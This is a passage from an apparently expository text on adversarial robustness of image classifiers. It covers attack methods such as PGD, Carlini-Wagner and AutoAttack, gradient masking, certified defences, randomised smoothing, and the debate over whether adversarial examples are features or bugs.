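Invalid images can also get into training. Bartoldson and colleagues altered the photograph of the horse with the weaker attack that they used in training, and the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. A network trained on such an image would have to learn to call it a horse.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports something similar for a different defence, which combines predictions from many layers of a network and several image resolutions. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images, with perturbations of at most 8/255, and a short list of classes. The audience agreed with the network's wrong answers, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This is an anecdote about two selected images, told by the defence's designer. It does little to support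 the defence, which had a robust accuracy of only 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

### Perturbations that sway people

Psychological experiments help explain why invalid images turn up here but not in the original panda example. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), 38 people saw pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32/255 and were made by attacking ten networks at once. People made more mistakes with these perturbations than with the same ones flipped upside down, so poorer image quality was not the only cause. When neither option was correct, people were more likely to choose the one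 the attack had targeted.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled people without changing the true class, because someone with unlimited time would generally still see the original class. If the true label is what careful labellers would say, a mistake made in a fifteenth of a second does not change it.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture, for example an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the version that an attack had pushed towards "cat" 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A network not used to create the attack made the same choice 85 per cent of the time. The effect on people is real but tiny, and even at 16/255 they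 made few mistakes when asked what a picture showed. So perturbations like these, at the usual radii, seem to leave the true label unchanged.

Perturbations made against a robust network can change the class that people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked several versions of one network and asked people to sort the images into nine kinds of animal. Perturbations made against the ordinary version had very little effect on people's answers. When perturbations of the same length were made against a version trained to resist attacks, about 90 per cent of answers differed from the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. The perturbations had an L2 length of 30, equivalent to changing every value by about 20/255, which is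 well beyond the radii that benchmarks use. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds, but the effect was much the same at up to 0.8 seconds.

A plausible explanation is that an attack changes the network's answer in the easiest way available. In an ordinary network, that usually means adding a pattern that means nothing to people. Training against attacks makes most of those patterns ineffective, so the attack has to alter features that survive small perturbations, and these are more often the ones that people use. Bartoldson and colleagues add that people and robust networks rely on overlapping ranges of coarse and fine detail. The overlap is far from complete, though. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the network, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik and Sipper, 2026) found that robust networks predict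 people's choices on synthetic images less well than other people do.

If this explanation is right, borrowed labels become less reliable as networks improve. Attacks on a weak network mostly produce valid images, so its low score is accurate, but a growing share of the errors counted against the strongest networks may not be real errors.

### How to check a benchmark

Some recent work checks the label, but for other kinds of change. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs partly covered by geometric masks and were right more than 93 per cent of the time at every level of difficulty, so the masks had left the classes intact. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for people to evaluate adversarial examples with no distance limit. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025),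 people judged only whether photographs had been altered, at radii up to 8/255, and not what the photographs showed, so their answers do not establish whether the true label stayed the same.

Correcting labels can change a conclusion even when nobody has altered the images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs selected because models fail on them. This kind of selection also picks up wrong labels, much as an attack picks up invalid images. With the original labels, 22 models trained on images and text scored on average 3.7 points below what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict, but with corrected labels they scored 2.1 points above it. On the half of the set where people had made the corrections, the models still fell short after correction, by 8.4 points instead of 12.5.

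For a norm-ball benchmark, a reasonable check would go like this:

1. Measure every perturbation. Fort found that an attack on the multi-resolution defence had started each round from the previous round's output, so that changes meant to stay within 8/255 could reach 160/255.
2. Draw a random sample of the successful attacks, separately for each network, since attacks on robust networks are more likely to change what people see.
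3. Mix in the unaltered originals and copies with the perturbation flipped, showing each person only one version of a picture.
4. Ask people from outside the project to label the images without a time limit. They should not know which images are altered, what the original label was or what the network answered.
5. Offer every class, plus "can't tell". *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that apparent agreement between people and networks depended heavily on which answers people could choose from.
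6. Decide in advance what counts as invalid, and report the score with and without the invalid images.

If S is the measured robust accuracy and v is the share of sampled failures that are invalid, the second score is

S / (1 − v · (1 − S))

With Bartoldson and colleagues' figures, S = 0.7371 and v = 727/2,629, the corrected score is 79.49 per cent. Labelling a sample of 300 failures would have been enough. If the same share of those images had been invalid, the 95 per cent range for the corrected score would have been roughly 78.3 to 80.7 per cent.

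The formula does not check the network's successes. To check them, researchers must instead search the ball for images that people assign to another class, as in the MNIST search, and test whether the network also changes its answer.

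## Searching for adversarial examples and reading a failed search

Measured robust accuracy depends on whether an attack finds the images that a network gets wrong. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, so the norm ball contains up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. An attack tests a few hundred or a few thousand of them, and most attacks choose them by following gradients. Following gradients works very well on ordinary networks, and the reason is easiest to see in a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values.

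### The linear explanation

Suppose that a classifier with two classes computes the score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

and answers according to whether s(x) is positive or negative. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. A perturbation r shifts the score by w·r, the sum of the products wᵢrᵢ. If every entry of r has size 8/255 and the same sign as its weight, all the products are positive, and the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, the products mostly cancel out, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The two perturbations have the same length in every p-norm, but the first moves the score 55 times as far.

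Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to argue that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, since designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Earlier explanations had attributed them to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Excessive linearity would explain why random noise did so little damage in the 2013 experiments, and why models without hidden layers fail too. On MNIST, a shallow classifier that computes one weighted sum per class got 99.9 per cent of test digits wrong at a radius of 0.25.

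The comparison with noise is sound, but it does not show that a shift of 0.96 is enough to change the answer, because that depends on the scores of ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues emphasise that the attack's effect can grow in proportion to the number of pixels while its L-infinity length stays the same. But the scores of ordinary images may grow in the same proportion, and then adding pixels does not make the classifier easier to fool.

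### One step along the gradient

The scores of a real network are not linear in the image, but for a small perturbation the loss is nearly so:

loss(x + r, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + r·g

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The last term has the same form as w·r. Under an L-infinity limit, the best perturbation therefore gives every entry the full size ε and the sign of the matching entry of g:

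r = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, the single step used to make the panda example. It finds the worst perturbation exactly for a logistic regression, because the score is linear, but gives only a quick guess for a deep network.

Other norms lead to other perturbations. The largest possible value of w·r when ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε is ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm, so L1 is the dual of L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. To change the answer, the perturbation must shift the score by |s(x)|, so the distance from x to a linear boundary is

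|s(x)| / ‖w‖_q

In the example, the weights have an L1 norm of 30.72 and an L2 norm of about 0.554. An image with a score of 0.5 is therefore 0.90 from the boundary in L2, but only 0.016 in L-infinity, which is about four brightness steps. (This ignores the limits on legal pixel values.)

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of a deep network changes along the way, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones:

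1. Start at a random point in the norm ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the legal range.
5. Repeat from the second step, then try again from other random starts.

In L-infinity, the update is

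xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)) )

where Proj is the pulling back. In L2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and Proj shrinks the perturbation if it has become too long.

The extra steps make a large difference. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 43 per cent of images correctly after a single step of 8/255 and none after PGD with 25 steps.

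PGD can still get stuck on a local peak of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss, though they could not rule out an isolated peak that all the runs had missed.

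### Looking for the smallest perturbation

PGD searches within a fixed radius. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their objective resembles the weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues had used:

minimise ‖r‖ₚ + c · h(x + r), with every pixel value legal

h(x′) = max( [highest score among the other classes] − [score of t], −κ )

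The scores are the network's raw outputs, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With κ = 0, h measures how far t's score is below the highest score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. A larger κ requires a more confident mistake, which is also more likely to fool other networks. The attack tries different values of c and keeps the smallest that works. To keep pixel values legal, it writes each one as (tanh(v) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts v freely.

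Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of h and found that the best produced perturbations about a third as long as the worst. On their CIFAR-10 network, their attack reached the easiest wrong class at an average L2 distance of 0.17, while DeepFool, an earlier attack, needed 0.85. Measuring this network's robustness with DeepFool would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of five.

### AutoAttack

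Both methods have settings, and choosing them badly makes a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning.

The first two use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

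The two versions of Auto-PGD differ in their loss. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when a network is nearly certain of its answer. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it can make the computer round the gradient to zero. The second uses a ratio that such a multiplication leaves unchanged:

DLR = −(z_y − [highest other score]) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

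Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and tries up to nine wrong classes as targets in turn.

| Attack | What it adds | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Sets its own step size | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Ignores the scale of the scores and tries several wrong classes | under 12 points |
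| FAB, targeted | Looks for the closest point across the boundary, not the highest loss | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, using scores but no gradients | 70 points |

For each attack, the last column shows how much higher the robust accuracy was than under the best single attack, on the network where that attack did worst. AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds, so the other attacks can make up for one that does very badly. For example, one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 89.48 per cent under the first attack and zero under the second.

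Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defence papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. For the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, it fell only three points, from 47.04 to 44.04 per cent, so their conjecture held up fairly well for their own network.

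### Defences that only stopped the attack

Adding an attack to a test can lower the score but never raise it:

true robust accuracy ≤ score under all the attacks together ≤ lowest score under any one of them

Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, but researchers have repeatedly mistaken a failed search for a robust network.

Defensive distillation is the classic case. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. The method trains one network, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape. During training, both networks divide their scores by a "temperature", such as 100, before the softmax. After training, the second network skips this division.

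Carlini and Wagner traced the attacks' failure to rounding. The second network learns scores about 100 times as large so that it can give confident answers despite the division. Without the division, its probabilities become so extreme that the gradient the attacks relied on rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks used the raw scores and succeeded on 100 per cent of images in L0, L2 and L-infinity. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had reduced the older attack's success from 91 to 0.5 per cent, but it did not affect the distance at which the new attack found adversarial examples, which shows that defensive distillation had barely moved the decision boundary.

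Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples even though the examples exist. Athalye and colleagues described several ways in which a defence can cause it, with a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients.** Some step in the defence, such as rounding, has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the defence as usual but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step merely cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.
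- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence makes random changes, so one gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages over many draws.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence runs a long loop, and the gradient becomes enormous or disappears on its way through. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access without proving it. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Four of the seven were tested on CIFAR-10, where the attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent. The other two defences both trained on adversarial examples.

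After that, designers of defences usually tested them with adaptive attacks, which are made for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences, although nearly all had been tested this way. The original tests often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Others maximised a loss that did not reliably indicate misclassification, so even the image with the highest loss could be classified correctly.

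One of the 13 keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient gives little information about the network's behaviour even a short distance away. The published robust accuracy of this defence was 52.4 per cent. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack alone, which does not need gradients, reduced this to 20.44 per cent, and the full AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50 per cent.

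Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. Croce and Hein claim only that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defence. These positions are compatible, because low accuracy under AutoAttack is enough to show that a defence fails, while high accuracy is a reason to design an attack for that particular network.

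### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

1. A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
2. An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. It should always succeed, since it could turn every image into the same grey.
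4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples in a ball where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger radius does not lead to more failures.

The table gives examples of some of these, with figures from Gomes. All the attacks had a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the numbers are percentages of images classified correctly. The SPSA attack estimates slopes from the network's outputs instead of computing gradients.

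| Network | No attack | One step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on one-step examples of size 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

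The third network is more accurate on images altered by the one-step attack than on the original images. Close to each original image, its loss rises steeply and then falls again, so the gradient gives the attack no useful direction. No one designed the network to behave this way, but training rewarded it for resisting one particular attack, and it learned to do so without becoming robust.

The problem with Adversarial Interpolation is harder to detect, because its accuracy stays between 73 and 76 per cent under one-step, PGD and SPSA attacks. Increasing the radius reveals it. Doubling the radius to 16/255 lowered accuracy by only another 3.5 points under PGD, and PGD with no limit still failed on 4 per cent of images.

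Gomes suggests a sixth sign, a large gap between a one-step attack and stronger ones. It seems less reliable, because the ordinary network in the first row has no defence and still shows such a gap.

The signs can show that a test has gone wrong, but their absence does little to show that it was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their own longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

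A careful evaluator therefore also varies the attack. They can add steps until accuracy stops falling, replace the loss, rescale the network's output scores, average over any randomness, and attack the whole system, including any step that processes the image first. Another easy check is to test the defended network on adversarial examples made for an undefended one, since these don't depend on the defended network's gradients.

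### Evaluation since 2025

Masking has since turned up in methods that many researchers trusted, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several cases. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, an established method of training against attacks, can mask gradients at certain settings of, for example, batch size and learning rate. Kassis and colleagues re-examined diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the cleaning process incorrectly and had sampled its randomness too few times. These problems correspond to the shattered and stochastic gradients described in 2018. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors, the robustness collapsed, even for systems that took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

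Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It handles cases where the gradient of one part of the loss is so much larger than the rest that it misdirects the search.

Automating adaptive attacks may be more feasible than it seemed in 2020. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark, by Carlini and a different group of co-authors, that tested whether language-model agents could break published defences by themselves. The best agent succeeded on 75 per cent of tasks written as tidy exercises, but on only 13 per cent of those that used researchers' original code. Another model succeeded on 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the tasks with original code. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably do better.

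*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* makes a different criticism, that robust accuracy is an average and hides the weakest cases. The audit picks training images that are probably near a decision boundary, replaces each label with the most plausible wrong one and trains the network with these new labels. It then searches for a perturbation that makes the network predict the original label. For a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, with 1 per cent of the training images relabelled, the search succeeded for 91.10 per cent of the relabelled images whose new labels the network had learned. A conventional attack at the same radius succeeded on only 36.82 per cent of correctly classified images.

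The comparison is less alarming than it sounds because the network was trained to give the wrong answer on the relabelled image, and a successful perturbation restores the right one. Most of the other training images contradict the false label, so the prediction unsurprisingly changes easily. The audit shows how fragile such memorised errors are, but it is weak evidence of how many ordinary images an attack has missed.

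### Certificates

A certificate approaches the problem from the other side. It proves that the network's answer is the same throughout a ball, so no attack, however clever, can change it there. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have both a correct answer and a certificate:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A certificate still relies on the borrowed label. The simplest way to obtain one is interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε and calculates, layer by layer, a range for every unit's output. If the final ranges guarantee that the true class scores higher than every other class, the image has a certificate. The ranges are usually too wide because the calculation ignores that different units depend on the same pixels. For example, if two units both output the same number u, which lies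 between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. Other relaxed methods track some of these dependencies. An image may still be robust even if a relaxed method fails to certify it.

Exact verification has no such slack, but it can take a very long time. Most networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes linear and the question is easy to answer, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Modern verifiers use relaxed bounds to speed up this division into cases (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Verifiers can also have bugs, and Talluri cites work by He and colleagues that found some in three established verifiers.

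Another approach is to design the network so that its score cannot change quickly. If moving an image by an L2 distance d changes the score by at most K·d, a classifier with two classes cannot change its answer within a distance of |s(x)|/K. For the linear score above, the smallest such K is ‖w‖₂, and the bound equals the distance to the boundary. For a deep network, multiplying the K values of the individual layers gives a valid K, but it is often far too large, so designers use layers that preserve distances as closely as possible. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters. At an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, these networks improved certified accuracy by up to 8 points over earlier networks of the same type.

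### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers altogether. In the form that Cohen and colleagues gave it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), it turns a network into a new, smoothed classifier. This adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the class that the network gives most often. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

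R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is 0.64 from the image, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves the image on its original side 90 per cent of the time. A curved boundary could produce the same percentages, but the theorem shows that the flat one is the worst case.

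The probabilities are estimated from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the top class, we can be 99.9 per cent sure only that p_A is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. More samples bring the radius closer to 0.64. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is slower than the original network and has to recognise very noisy images.

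*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.75 and 32.7 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. The method combines a special network design with random noise.

### The gap between the bounds

Melis and colleagues give both bounds in L-infinity for the same networks, which they trained to be easy to certify. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

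| Dataset and radius | No attack | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

For these networks, existing attacks already find an adversarial example for nearly every image that has one. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a better attack could lower the score by less than one point.

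Networks trained only to resist attacks are much harder to certify. Each network in the table learned partly from a "teacher" of the same design that had trained on PGD examples. The CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 was more accurate than the network it taught, both on ordinary images (73.55 per cent) and under AutoAttack (41.99 per cent). But the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. Its true robust accuracy could in principle be anywhere between zero and 42 per cent. It is probably close to the upper end, since networks trained this way have withstood years of attacks, but nobody has proved it.

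The best results for the two bounds are also far apart. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39 per cent, for SortNet, a specialised network whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also calls methods of this kind the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in this setting. The network whose failures Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people scored 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack, 33 points more. This gap means that ranking networks by certified accuracy would put many of the most accurate ones near the bottom, because certified accuracy depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as on how robust it is. The gap is between two different networks, so it does not measure the uncertainty about either.

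## Diagnosing vulnerability: causes in the data and the training

If people still see the original class in an adversarial example, the network has made a real error. The error is evidence of a fault in training only if different data, a different loss or a different procedure would have prevented it and also made the network more accurate on other inputs that matter. Researchers have proposed several causes for such errors, and not all of them are training faults by this standard.

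### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable partly because they have learned something true about their data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, coded y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

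and robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation r that the radius allows:

average of [ min over r of y · f(x + r) ] > 0

If every cat photograph came from a camera that brightened alternate pixels by 1/255, and every dog photograph from one that darkened them by the same amount, this pattern would identify the animal perfectly. It would be a useful but non-robust feature, invisible to people and reversible by a perturbation of 2/255. Nothing in ordinary training favors ears and tails over such a pattern, because any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss.

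To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else pointed to the right answer:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Perturb each training image, by an L2 length of at most 0.5, to make the network answer with the next class on the list. For cats, this is "deer".
3. Store the perturbed image with the new label.
4. Train a fresh network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

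The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, since all the cats have the label "deer". Anyone who learned from the visible content of the pictures would call real cats deer and score close to zero on the real test images. The network trained from scratch on this set classified 43.7 per cent of those images correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version with random target classes, and repeated both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, with a perturbation radius of 3.

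| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, with that label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, with that label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The random version gives higher scores but weaker evidence. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation towards "deer" may also slightly strengthen visible signs of a deer, and a network could learn from many such hints. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this can happen with random targets. In the next-class version, the visible signs consistently point to the wrong answer, so relying on them should lower the score. The network trained on that version gave only 16.2 per cent of test images the wrong label that the visible signs suggested.

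A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations against a network trained to resist attacks, the fresh network classified 5.8 per cent of the test images correctly and gave 65.5 per cent of them the shifted label. Small perturbations hardly change the output of a network trained this way, so these perturbations had added little to the images, and the fresh network learned from the images' visible content.

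They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced the same response as the original in the last hidden layer of an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on the altered images gave an accuracy of 85.4 per cent on real test images and 48.2 per cent under attack at an L2 radius of 0.25, compared with 95.25 and 4.49 per cent for ordinary training on the original images. So the same training procedure can produce a much more robust network from different data. The effect is limited, though. At a radius of 0.5, accuracy under attack fell to 21.85 per cent, while training directly against attacks reached 70.9 per cent. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the experiment with L-infinity attacks at 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Accuracy under attack was only 2.0 per cent with the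 altered dataset, compared with 61.6 per cent with training against attacks. They found that the altered images still contained non-robust features.

If a network relies on such features, a low robustness score is poor evidence that it failed to learn from its data. The regularities it found hold for new images from the same source. They also held in CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the network trained on next-class labels scored 44 per cent. Judged by error on ordinary data, the network has not failed. It does fall short if it was supposed to use the features that people use, and it may fall short on a wider range of inputs, because a pattern that depends on a camera or a file format could be missing from other images.

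The experiments don't identify the features, which need not be artefacts like the camera pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small but informative details that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a network would have learned something sensible but given it too much weight.

### Bugs of a single network

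Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that other adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. Nakkiran trained one target network and ten others of the same design from different random starts. The attack then looked for perturbations that made the target network give a chosen wrong class while the other ten kept the right one:

minimise loss(target network, wrong class) + average loss(other ten, true class)

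Nakkiran's variant of PGD succeeded on 98.6 per cent of images with perturbations of up to 8/255, nearly as often as ordinary PGD. But a new network of the same design, trained on the same images, assigned the chosen wrong class to only 0.8 per cent of the perturbed images, compared with 52.1 per cent of the ordinary PGD examples. The weak spots that the variant exploited were therefore specific to the network it attacked.

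These perturbations also taught a fresh network nothing when Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with them. The network classified 2.5 per cent of real test images correctly and gave 75.9 per cent the shifted label, as a person taught from the same images would have. With PGD perturbations, the network classified 23.7 per cent correctly. Nakkiran's summary is that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well".

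In a second example, the vulnerability clearly comes from the training. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a classifier that uses overall brightness withstands perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 could then change its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

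Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that fixing the bugs would leave the features in place. That seems right, but it also means we can't tell from an adversarial example alone which kind of weakness the attack exploited.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, also questioned the original experiment. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1 per cent test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these unperturbed images and their wrong labels reached 49.7 per cent on the real test set. Another network, trained on pictures of clothing labelled by a digit classifier, correctly classified 91 per cent of MNIST digits. Wallace concludes that perturbations are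 unnecessary, because the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them.

Engstrom and colleagues answer that the labels carry information about features. If a half-trained network labels a horse on a green background "frog", the next network can learn from that mistake that green suggests frogs, which is often true. They add that Nakkiran's perturbed images were also labelled with a network's own answers, yet a new network learned almost nothing useful from them. This answer is fairly convincing, but Wallace's result still shows that learning from apparently mislabelled images is less remarkable than it sounds. It also shows that the 43.7 per cent measures what one network could pass on to another, which isn't necessarily everything the dataset contains.

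Crawford and colleagues have since developed a way to measure the distinction between bugs and features. They train four more copies of a network from different random starts and compare the copies' average output on the original and perturbed images. If the output hardly changes, they call the example a bug. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of the successful examples at the smallest radii were bugs, while at larger radii PGD mostly altered features that the copies also used. For a network trained against attacks, perturbations had to reach 32/255 before they could alter such shared features. The distinction is one of degree, and it assumes that the copies learn much the same things.

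Another test, which takes less computation, applies the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to the adversarial examples. At a radius of 16/255, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time after these changes. Bugs made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent went back to the original label. Bugs therefore seem to be fragile, and changing the training can reduce them. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, protected mainly against bugs in these experiments.

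### Why adversarial examples transfer

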